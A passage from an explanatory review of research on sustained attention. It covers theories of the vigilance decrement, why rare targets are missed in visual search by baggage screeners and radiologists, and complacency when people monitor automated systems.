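Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested the prediction about rest. An oval appeared on a screen every 1.2 seconds, and 521 students had to notice when it was slightly farther from the centre than usual. After three and a half minutes, some students rested for just under two minutes while a countdown ran, and some continued the task. During that time, others had to remember letters, remember the positions of dots, or look for the letter O among Ds.

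If specific resources run down, people should recover more when the interruption has less in common with the main task. Rest should help most, followed by remembering letters, then the dots and the letter search in either order, and continuing the main task should help least. Helton and Russell found this pattern for both accuracy and response time. They pointed out that their theory allowed two of the 120 possible orders of the five conditions, so the results would match it by chance one time in 60.

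That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If people get tired or fed up, rest should work best and carrying on should work worst. The other three conditions can then fall into only six orders, two of which fit the theory, so the distinctive part of its prediction had a one in three chance of coming true by luck on each measure. The experiment is stronger evidence against a simple underload theory, because watching a countdown is hardly more stimulating than a memory game.

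Evidence is also mixed for depletion theory's prediction that harder tasks cause steeper declines. Some experiments found steeper declines when people had to remember positions during the watch. But in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026), Curley, Rhodes and colleagues had 30 adults compare two lines either with each other or with a length held in memory. Accuracy dropped slightly after the first quarter of the experiment, but the drop was no steeper when people had to use memory. To the researchers' surprise, people made more false alarms when they did not have to use memory. Thirty people are too few to rule out a small effect of memory on the decline.

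A more basic objection is that the theory can be circular. If the only sign that resources have run out is that performance has fallen, their depletion cannot explain the fall. David Navon made this criticism in 1984, and Helton and Russell concede that resource theorists have often been unclear about what the resources are. Blood flow in the brain declines along with detections during a watch, which gives researchers an independent measure, but this decline could result from reduced effort rather than cause the fall in detections. Blood sugar was another candidate, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites reports that low blood sugar did not affect tasks requiring sustained attention.

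The underload theory also has some support. The same review cites experiments in which people did better with a second task or more varied signals. In one, performance declined when the mental load was low or high but not when it was intermediate, so each theory could be right about different jobs. Other researchers have not always been able to reproduce that result.

### When thoughts drift

Thomson, Besner and Smilek, who later disputed the evidence for falling sensitivity, tried to combine the two ideas in 2015. In their resource control theory, people have as much attention at the end of a watch as at the start, but give less of it to the task. By default, the mind wanders to thoughts unrelated to the task. Keeping it on the display takes executive control, the ability to hold a goal in mind and resist distraction. As executive control weakens during the watch, more attention goes to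 other thoughts. If the theory is right, executive control and detections should decline together.

Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, tested this with data from 617 people who did a 33-minute task. On most trials, people reported which way a central arrow pointed and ignored the arrows beside it. Side arrows pointing the other way slow people down and cause errors, and this effect is larger when a person's executive control is weaker. On a fifth of the trials, people had to notice that the central arrow was out of line, and on another fifth, they had to stop a countdown as fast as possible.

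As the theory predicts, people noticed fewer displaced arrows as the task went on, and conflicting arrows disrupted them more. But the two changes were only weakly correlated (−0.14), so differences in one accounted for only about 2 percent of the differences in the other. Luna and colleagues also found that even the third of participants whose executive control held up best detected fewer signals over time. The results for the countdown were inconsistent.

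The researchers could not reliably measure how each person's executive control changed, which would make a real link look weaker. They also found a similar small effect on detections in data from another 340 people. Even so, if weakening control were the main cause of the decline, as the theory holds, the effect should probably have been larger. It is also unclear why control would weaken if resources stay constant. One suggestion is that people settle for less effortful ways of doing the task once they learn that signals are unlikely, which would again explain the decline by expectations.

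In other experiments, researchers have asked people directly about their thoughts. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, had 310 students do a ten-minute online task. The students pressed a key for every digit except 3, which made up about 5 percent of the digits. Fifteen times during the task, they rated how focused they had just been, from 1 (completely on-task) to 5 (completely off-task).

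Accuracy fell by about 7 percent between the first third of the task and the last, while ratings of mind wandering rose by 26 percent. People whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (r = −0.48). The increase in mind wandering was small, however, from an average rating of 1.4 to about 1.8, and the accuracy scores were rough because each person saw only five 3s in each third of the task. The correlation also does not show which change caused the other. People may lose accuracy because they are thinking about something else, or their thoughts may wander because they have already stopped trying.

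To separate the two, researchers need to change one and see whether the other follows. Martínez-Pérez, Andreu and colleagues tried this with 78 students in a similar 18-minute task in *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* (2023). Some students had to hold back their response to one digit in nine and others to two in nine, and the researchers considered the one-in-nine version more demanding. Half of each group also received a weak electric current through the scalp over part of the prefrontal cortex, and the other half a sham treatment.

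When students had to withhold a response to only one digit, their accuracy on it fell from 59 percent to 50 percent. When there were two such digits, accuracy stayed at around 65 percent. The number of digits did not affect mind wandering. The current increased mind wandering in the second half of the task but did not affect the decline in accuracy. Students who received it reported off-task thoughts at 53 percent of the questions in that half, compared with 42 percent in the sham group. Martínez-Pérez and colleagues concluded that the decline in accuracy and the increase in mind wandering came from different processes, and that depletion explained the decline in accuracy better than resource control did.

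The evidence against mind wandering as the cause is more convincing than the evidence for depletion. If mind wandering caused the decline, making people's thoughts wander more should have made it steeper, and there was no sign of this. But the version of the task that supposedly depleted people faster also had half as many signals and required more repetitive key-pressing, so learned expectations or mindlessness could explain the steeper decline just as well. The study also doesn't establish that the decline and mind wandering are unrelated. The correlation between them was −0.21, just short of statistical significance, and it compared the decline with the overall amount of mind wandering rather than with its increase.

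### Is the watch still worth the effort?

Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that people disengage because of opportunity cost, the value of whatever they could be doing instead. The longer someone stays with one task, the less they usually gain by continuing and the more attractive the alternatives become, a change they feel as boredom. They need not compare the options consciously, and the alternative can be as simple as thinking about dinner. Unlike depletion, this theory predicts that the decline among people doing equally hard tasks will depend on how much each has to gain from doing well and what else they could do.

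*Inattention over time-on-task* (Drody, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which students did a monitoring task and could turn on a video lecture whenever they liked. The proportion watching the video rose from about 18 percent at the start to 37 percent by the end. Boredom also rose, the students reported putting in less effort, and their hit rate fell. Drody and colleagues argue that people who were running out of mental resources should have been less inclined to take on a second activity. This argument is reasonable unless the students were watching the video to rest.

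They then examined whether an incentive to do well would change the pattern. They used data that Ralph and colleagues had collected from 166 students, who were asked to press a key whenever a letter matched the one before it. About half of the students were told that they could leave with full course credit after roughly 20 minutes if they performed well enough, but would otherwise have to do another 20 minutes. Everyone actually stopped after 20 minutes. The typical student had the video on for 15 of the 468 trials with this promise and 212 without it.

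Drody and colleagues reanalysed these data to see how behaviour changed over time, and ran a second experiment in which they also asked students about their motivation during the task. In both, video watching increased less and performance declined less in the more motivated group. Motivation fell in both groups, but more slowly among those with an incentive. The letters were equally hard for everyone, so opportunity cost would predict this kind of difference. Part of it may simply be that the video played right above the letters, so students who left it off had less to distract them. An incentive might help less in a control room with nothing else to watch.

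Two other experiments cited by Luna and colleagues suggest that incentives can also affect the decline itself. In one, people who had been working for an hour partly recovered after an unexpected offer of money. In the other, the prospect of losing a large sum for a mistake reduced the decline.

The evidence on interest is weaker. Schwartzman and colleagues asked students after the task how motivated and interested they had been. Students who gave higher ratings had a smaller increase in mind wandering and more consistent response times, but their accuracy did not decline significantly less. The study did not try to change how interested students were, and because they gave their ratings afterwards, those whose minds had wandered may have concluded from this that they were not interested. Schwartzman and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit both resource control and opportunity cost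 theories.

The opportunity cost explanation can become circular in the same way as depletion, because any fall in performance can be explained by saying that the alternatives must have become more attractive. Researchers therefore need to manipulate the alternatives separately. Tam and Inzlicht did this by letting some people switch freely between videos before restricting them to one. These people were more bored by the single video than people who watched a single video first, even though both groups had only one video available during that part of the experiment.

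### What each explanation means for a dull, reliable system

Suppose a technician watches the controls of a water-treatment plant where a fault appears about once a month. If monitoring depletes her mental resources, she needs rest and a display that is easier to read, and extra duties will worsen the decline. If she has too little to do, extra duties or more variety might help, while a break with nothing to do would help little. Under the resource-control account, it may help to keep her mindful of the watch's purpose, or to end the watch before her control over her attention weakens. Under the opportunity-cost account, it may help to give her a reason to care about the next hour, such as a reward, or to remove more tempting things to do.

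Expectations are harder to change, because the operator is right to think that faults are rare. If she believed they were more common, she could report weaker signs of a fault, but she would also raise more false alarms. Her incentives pose a similar problem, because she could ignore the display on almost any day without consequence, and she learns from experience that watching it gains very little.

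### Several causes together

In *Advances in vigilance research*, an editorial introducing a collection of new papers, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude that no existing theory fully explains the decline. They attribute it to a combination of attentional control, motivation, opportunity cost, mind wandering, the environment and limits of the brain. This is a reasonable reading of mixed evidence, but it does not predict which cause will matter most in a particular job, so it is not yet a theory. Lupiáñez and colleagues also describe Schwartzman's study as showing the effect of increasing motivation and interest, but the study only measured them.

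Curley and colleagues describe a more specific combination of fatigue and motivation, called the hybrid framework of fatigue. In this model, people increasingly want to stop working as time passes, and they manage their effort partly by taking "microlapses", or very short rests. They can also try harder when their performance slips.

A pure depletion theory can explain why rest helps, but it cannot easily explain why people improve without rest. An offer of money can improve performance, as did the telephone call that revived Mackworth's participants, but neither refills an exhausted supply. Students in a three-hour lecture used their laptops for unrelated things most often near the beginning and middle, and less towards the end, when their resources should have been lowest. Defenders of depletion can reply that the brain keeps a reserve of energy for when effort seems worthwhile, and some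 researchers have suggested that this reserve is glycogen, a stored form of glucose. But then the decline depends partly on what people think is worth the effort, which is the motivational explanation.

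## Why are rare signals missed even at the start of a watch?

People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, even at the start of a watch. Most of the evidence for this prevalence effect comes from visual search, in which a person looks for a target among other objects and reports whether it is there. The picture usually stays on the screen until the person answers, unlike a jump of Mackworth's pointer, so someone who stops paying attention for a moment can still find the target.

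### Looking for tools

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, examined whether rarity could contribute to errors in jobs such as searching luggage for knives or checking mammograms (breast X-rays) for tumours. Their participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30 percent, and they decided much faster that a picture had no tool.

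In 2007, Wolfe and other colleagues found the same effect with simulated X-rays of airport baggage. People missed 20 percent of targets when half the bags contained one, and 46 percent when one bag in 50 did. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe report in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (2010) that people can miss 30 to 40 percent of targets that appear in 1 or 2 percent of pictures.

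Experimenters have to show a great many pictures to collect enough rare targets, so time on task could explain some of these misses. It can't be the whole explanation, because a 2007 experiment in Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* found more misses at lower prevalence even when the number of pictures stayed the same. One group of ten people missed 10 percent of tools when half of 200 pictures contained one, and 19 percent when one in ten of 200 did. They missed 31 percent at 2 percent prevalence, with 1,000 pictures. Half the participants started with the rarest targets and half finished with them, and the order made no systematic difference.

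Rarity also matters for each type of target separately. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Thirty of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these items only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so expectation may not be the only reason they missed them. Still, a fairly common category of target can include types that people miss most of the time.

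### A stricter cutoff or a shorter search?

A person searching a picture has to judge whether each object is a target and decide when to give up and answer "no". When targets are rare, people could become stricter about what they count as a target, or they could stop searching sooner. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner originally favoured the second explanation. They suggested that after many correct "no" answers, people speed up until they give up in less time than it usually takes to find a target.

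Kunar and colleagues point out that false alarms fall as misses rise. A stricter cutoff would produce this pattern. Haste alone does not fit it, because people who rush would be expected to make more mistakes of every kind.

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) tested whether people make mistakes because they give the usual answer too quickly. If so, people should rush to say "yes" when 98 percent of bags contain a target. They made more false alarms, but their "yes" answers were no faster, and they became very slow to say "no". In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert gradually raised and lowered prevalence over 1,000 bags. People's cutoff for saying "yes" and the time they took to say "no" changed with prevalence, while their sensitivity and the time they took to say "yes" stayed the same. Wolfe and Van Wert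 concluded that prevalence affects both how much evidence people require and how long they search.

Eye tracking also supports both explanations. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, report that people look directly at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare. Other eye-tracking studies have found that when people do look at a target, they are more likely to dismiss it if targets are rare. Which mechanism matters more may depend on the task. A study of dynamic search, where the display changes as people look, attributes the effect to how much evidence people require, rather than to when they stop searching (*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds…*).

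If people missed rare targets mainly because they stopped searching too early, making them take longer should help. Fleck and Mitroff describe an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues penalised people for answering too fast. People slowed down but still missed many of the rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff were not convinced that this ruled out early stopping as the main cause, because participants could have avoided the penalty by waiting before they began to search.

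### Mistakes that people notice

Fleck and Mitroff proposed that people often see the rare target but have already pressed the key for "no". They gave a second group of ten people a key that reversed their answer to the previous picture. Neither group received feedback, so people could correct only the mistakes they noticed themselves.

| Pictures containing a tool | Misses, no correction key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
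|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People used the key almost entirely to correct misses, and recovered well over half of the rarest tools they had missed. The group without the key also seemed to notice some of their mistakes, since they answered about 0.16 seconds more slowly just after missing a rare tool than just before.

In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, misses rose from 4 to 10 percent as signals became rarer, even after people had corrected their errors. The increase was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a real effect, so the paper goes too far in concluding that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct them. The results do show that hasty answers can look like a stricter cutoff. In the group that could not correct its answers, the average hit and false-alarm rates give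 a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, as though only the cutoff had changed. But people who press "no" too soon also report fewer signals and make fewer false alarms, so we cannot tell from these rates whether a "no" was hasty or considered.

The correction key is less useful when targets are hard to recognise, because people can correct a miss only if they recognise the target, such as a hammer, just after answering. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, note that the chance to correct answers does not remove the prevalence effect in difficult searches.

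### Does rarity make the mind wander?

People may also pay less attention when there is rarely anything to find. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search pictures for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in half the pictures for one group and a tenth for the other. Both groups saw 1,420 pictures, and after a quarter of them, people reported whether they had just been thinking about the task or something else.

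The group with rare targets missed more of them. Several analyses also found more mind wandering in this group, and people in both groups were less accurate when their minds had wandered. Once Dewis and colleagues accounted for mind wandering, adding target prevalence did little to improve most of their statistical models. They concluded that mind wandering explains much of the difference in misses, but that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

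The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The model that best predicted misses included no effect of prevalence on mind wandering and could not explain why one group missed more targets than the other. Several of the models also differed only slightly. The answers about mind wandering may also be unreliable. Dewis and colleagues withheld feedback so that people would not blame a mistake on wandering thoughts, but Fleck and Mitroff's participants often noticed their misses without feedback.

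Mind wandering also cannot explain the response times. Rarity made people faster to say that there was no target, whereas mind wandering made them slower. The faster answers are one of the most consistent features of the prevalence effect.

Lapses may matter more when the display continues whether or not people respond. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) had 56 people watch a stream of images and respond to any that stayed on the screen slightly longer than usual. These longer images made up 10, 15 or 20 percent of the stream. People had a lower d′ when the longer images were less common, which could result from more frequent lapses but not from a change in cutoff.

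### When people learn about their mistakes

Rarity can make people stricter or more lenient about what counts as a signal, depending on whether they get feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range dropped from 50 to 10 percent without warning. People became stricter about calling a dot blue when they were told after each answer whether it was correct, and more lenient when they were not.

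Lyu and colleagues think that people adjust how readily they say "yes" based on the information they have. When targets are rare, most of the mistakes that feedback reveals are likely to be false alarms, because there are many more non-targets to get wrong. People try to reduce these errors by saying "yes" less often. Without feedback, they may notice only that they are saying "no" more than before, and compensate by saying "yes" to doubtful items.

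Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar difference when people searched for a T among Ls. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets at 20 percent prevalence than at 80 percent. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses but made more false alarms when targets were rare.

Feedback cannot be essential, because Fleck and Mitroff found the low-prevalence effect without it, as did Dewis and colleagues. Fleck and Mitroff had told participants how common the tools would be, so they did not need feedback to learn this. In reviewing the research for their meta-analysis of 29 publications, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), Caruso, Fox and colleagues argue that feedback works by changing how common people expect targets to be. They also describe a change in cutoff, rather than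 sensitivity, as a consistent finding across visual search studies. Horowitz reached the same conclusion in an earlier meta-analysis.

### Airport officers and radiologists

Training does not remove the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues had newly trained officers from US airport checkpoints search X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The officers found a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

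The experiment does not isolate the effect of prevalence, because the fourth set was also the only one with feedback, and the officers had more practice by then. Practice normally helps people distinguish weapons from harmless objects, but the officers also became more willing to report a weapon, which fits a change in what they expected to find.

Fleck and Mitroff had doubted that the effect would apply to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while participants in the tool search spent less than three seconds on each picture. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues seemed to support them, because prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well readers separate diseased from healthy cases regardless of their cutoff. But a stricter cutoff can increase misses without changing this measure. Gur and colleagues reanalysed the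 data in 2008 and found that prevalence had changed the radiologists' confidence ratings in a way that suggested a different cutoff.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of an urban hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, which raised the prevalence of cancer in the workload from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. Fourteen radiologists read the test cases, one per case, and none reported recognising a case as a test. Nine months after this part of the study ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

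The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic but only 12 percent in the laboratory. All six readers in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, but this difference could be due to chance. The vigilance decrement cannot explain the result, because a three-hour session devoted to test cases would be more likely to increase misses than reduce them.

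The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that a false alarm would not send a healthy woman for further tests, which could have made them more willing to report doubtful cases. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that a perfect comparison is impossible, since radiologists would notice if half their real patients had cancer. The average error rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a stricter cutoff may not be the only reason the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic. However, each estimate is based on only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases.

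### How many rare signals should an ideal observer miss?

It is often sensible to require more evidence for something rare. Signal detection theory's rule for the best cutoff, β, can be written in terms of prevalence:

required likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [stakes on non-signals ÷ stakes on signals]

Here p is the prevalence, and the stakes on an item are the value of judging it correctly plus the harm of getting it wrong.

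To find the hit rate this implies, suppose that the evidence follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for non-signals and on d′ for signals. If the required ratio is β, the observer should report any item whose evidence exceeds

x = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(β) ÷ d′

The hit rate is then Φ(d′ − x), where Φ is again the proportion of a standard normal curve below a value. For a d′ of 2 and equal stakes, the results are as follows.

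| Prevalence | Required ratio | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.7% | under 0.001% |

The observer's eyesight and attention are the same in every row. At a prevalence of 0.01, 10,000 items include 100 signals. With the best cutoff, the observer misses about 90 of them and makes about 5 false alarms, or about 95 errors in all. With the neutral cutoff from the first row, the observer would miss only 16 signals but make about 1,570 false alarms. An observer who makes as few errors as possible will therefore miss most rare signals that are hard to tell from non-signals. If the signals were clearer, with a d′ of 4, the best cutoff at the same prevalence would catch about 80 percent of them.

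For most monitors, the consequences of errors matter as well as their number. If the stakes on a signal are 99 times those on a non-signal, the required ratio at a prevalence of 0.01 becomes 99 × 1/99, or 1. This restores the neutral cutoff and an 84 percent hit rate. The extra false alarms are worth accepting because, if a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss as 99, the errors total about 3,100 units with the neutral cutoff and 8,900 with the strict one.

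A high miss rate is therefore not enough to show that a monitor has made poor decisions. We also need to know whether the monitor gave the right weight to the harm of a miss. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed 30 percent of the cancers. With the same d′ of 1.4 and prevalence of 1 percent, an observer who maximised accuracy, treating errors on cancers and on healthy cases as equally bad, would have missed more than 99 percent. The radiologists' hit and false-alarm rates imply a cutoff close to neutral, as if they considered the stakes on a cancer to be about 80 times those on a healthy case. This is a rough calculation from a small number of cases, and whether 80 is too low is a medical and ethical question.

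The formula also assumes that the monitor has examined the item and given a considered answer, so it does not justify misses caused by accidentally overlooking part of a picture or pressing the wrong key in a hurry.

People respond to the stakes, but perhaps not enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. However, prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two favoured different targets. Instructions may do even less. Fleck and Mitroff told participants to treat the target tools as dangerous items they must not miss, and warned them against habitually answering "no". When participants could not correct their answers, they still missed nearly a third of the rarest tools.

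## Do people check a machine less when it fails less often?

In the search experiments, people had to find the signals themselves. When a person supervises a machine that does the searching, they can also miss a signal because they rely on the machine to find it. In several experiments, people caught fewer failures when the machine was more reliable or its reliability stayed constant. But this happened mainly when they had other work to do, and few of the experiments recorded how often people checked the machine.

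### What counts as complacency

Aviation investigators were already using "complacency" to classify incidents in the 1970s. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) cites a NASA coding manual that defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition is hard to apply because it depends on a state of mind that an investigator cannot observe.

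Later definitions refer to behaviour. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most include the three elements of the definition given earlier: a person monitors an automated system, the monitoring falls below some standard, and as a result the person misses a failure or notices it late.

The second element is the hardest to establish. A person watching 40 gauges can miss a failure on one of them while checking all 40 as often as her instructions require. To show that she was complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how often to check and a record of how often she did. Many researchers have recorded only whether people missed failures or were slow to notice them, but a miss could also come from a lapse of attention or a strict cutoff for what counts as a failure. The choice of standard also matters, because checking a reliable machine less can be sensible.

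Complacency differs from automation bias, which means following a machine's advice instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. Suppose a pharmacist uses software that screens prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and her employer requires her to read every prescription the software passes. If she stops reading them and a dangerous one gets through, she has been complacent. If the software recommends a dose and she accepts it despite a blood test showing it is too high for the patient, she has shown automation bias. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described both monitoring failures and biased decisions as results of relying too much on automation.

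Complacency and automation bias may share some causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment on automation bias in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Effort probably affects complacency too, since checking a machine always takes some.

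Trust is an attitude towards a machine and differs from complacency, which is a way of monitoring it. A pilot can trust an autopilot completely and still check it every minute because the airline's rules require this. Trust also doesn't always change with reliability. In an experiment described in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people's trust depended on the automation's initial reliability but did not follow later changes, even though they received immediate feedback on their performance. According to *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, there is little evidence on whether trust affects where people look. Researchers who want to know how often people check a machine therefore have to measure that directly rather than rely on trust ratings.

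### Three tasks on one screen

Raja Parasuraman and colleagues at the Catholic University of America ran the best-known experiments on complacency, using a simple flight simulation.

Participants had three tasks. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to keep two tanks at the right level. The third task was to monitor four gauges, whose pointers normally fluctuated around the middle of the scale. Occasionally a pointer shifted away from the middle, which counted as a malfunction.

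Participants did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while a computer monitored the gauges. When the computer detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and participants had ten seconds from the start of the malfunction to notice the pointer and press a key.

There were 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues varied how many of them the computer caught:

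| Condition | Caught by the computer, per ten minutes | Left for the person, per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

The 24 participants each completed four half-hour sessions. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the computer stopped catching malfunctions altogether.

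People in the variable condition soon caught most of the failures, and their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth ten-minute block. In the constant conditions, the detection rate stayed low until the computer stopped working. It then improved but still did not reach the variable group's level.

The published version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), reports that people monitoring automation with constant reliability did substantially worse after about 20 minutes. The groups' performance differed by then, but this does not mean that the constant-reliability group watched well for 20 minutes and then declined, as they would in a vigilance decrement.

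The instructions make it harder to attribute the misses to complacency. During training, Parasuraman and colleagues asked participants to give the three tasks equal attention. Before the experiment, they told participants that the gauges would now be automated and that they should focus on tracking and fuel. They added that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. Someone who looked at the gauges only occasionally was focusing on the other tasks as told, but was neglecting the instruction to catch failures. The experiment did not specify how often to look, so it shows that people missed failures but not how far their checking fell below a standard.

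### Did constancy or the number of failures matter?

The data do not support the idea that people in the constant condition missed failures because they saw fewer of them. Over the first 100 minutes, the computer left each person 20 malfunctions to catch with constant high reliability, 70 with constant low reliability and 45 with variable reliability. If the two constant groups were the same size, their combined average was also 45. Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference in detection between the people left with 20 malfunctions and those left with 70.

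Parasuraman and colleagues drew their explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people can form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and then stop questioning it if it keeps behaving the same way. Even a poor machine that misses seven faults in 16 can be predictable. People have more reason to watch a machine whose performance changes every ten minutes. The researchers also found that the variable group did the tracking and fuel tasks as well as the others, so these people did not seem to be catching more failures by neglecting those tasks.

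The early results are a problem for this explanation. During the first ten minutes, the variable group had not yet experienced a change in reliability, so they were in the same situation as people in the constant conditions. Yet the report describes the variable group's advantage as "present early". It was not statistically significant in that block, but it was in the next one, after only one change. Some of the gap may therefore have been a chance difference between small groups. However, both groups had done about equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand during training, and the gap grew over the sessions.

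The experiment is good but not conclusive evidence that it matters whether reliability stays constant. It is much weaker evidence that the level of reliability doesn't matter. If the groups were equal in size, only six people worked at each constant level, too few to rule out even a fairly large difference. The high level was also not very high, since the computer missed one malfunction in eight.

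### Does a higher level of reliability make people miss more?

Larger or more realistic experiments have found that the level of reliability has an effect. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, at Banaras Hindu University in India, tested 120 people who were not pilots on a similar simulation with low, moderate or high reliability. People given high, unchanging reliability were more complacent, which the researchers defined as being unable to detect an automation malfunction. They also rated their mental workload lower after the test than before it. In an earlier experiment summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

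In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) objected that earlier experiments had used machines far less reliable than real ones. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. As reliability increased, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Bailey and Scerbo concluded that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring.

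These results show that people miss a larger share of failures when the machine is more reliable, but not that they check it less. A more reliable machine fails less often, so the prevalence effect alone could make people miss a larger share of its failures, even if they looked at the displays just as often.

To separate the two, researchers need to know where people looked. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues tracked the eyes of 96 people as each monitored three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. If people check reliable machines less, they should have looked least at the 95 percent display and missed more of its failures.

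Participants divided their attention about equally among the displays throughout the experiment, and they caught failures mostly equally well at all three levels. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people who monitor several automated displays tend to trust or distrust them as one system.

This is a clear null result for differences in reliability between machines that people watch side by side. It doesn't show what would happen if all three machines improved together. People might then look at all three less because the whole system had become more reliable. Participants may also never have learned which display was the most reliable. Either way, someone who supervises a mixture of machines may not concentrate on the least reliable one without help.

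### When there is other work to do

The strongest evidence about competing tasks comes from the second of two experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. The two experiments had 40 participants in total. In the second, people only monitored the gauges, with no tracking or fuel management. They detected the computer's failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether its reliability was constant or variable.

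In this experiment, constant reliability made people miss failures only when they also had an aircraft to fly. This is because people with two other tasks can use the time they save by not watching the gauges, while people with nothing else to do gain little by looking away. The result limits what we can infer about someone whose only job is to watch one screen. Such a person may still suffer a vigilance decrement, but the watch in this experiment was too easy or too short to make detection poor.

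In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor the gauges without a computer's help and automated one of their other tasks for ten minutes at a time. During those periods, people responded faster to malfunctions on the gauges. They also seemed to catch more of them, although that improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. The benefit shrank with practice. The other tasks had evidently been taking attention from the gauges, at least until people became good at doing everything together.

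Workload had a similar effect when people monitored only automated displays. In the 2019 experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, 96 people each did the task under both high and low workload, and they caught fewer failures when the workload was high. They spread their attention evenly among the displays, so they apparently did not cope with the extra work by ignoring the most reliable one.

An older experiment found almost no complacency. In 1989, the US aviation regulator was planning to give air traffic controllers a computer that would warn them of possible conflicts between aircraft. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) expected people to depend on such an aid and miss the conflicts it did not report. They had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours, with eight aircraft on each of two flight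 paths. The students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. A message on the screen alerted half of the students to these events.

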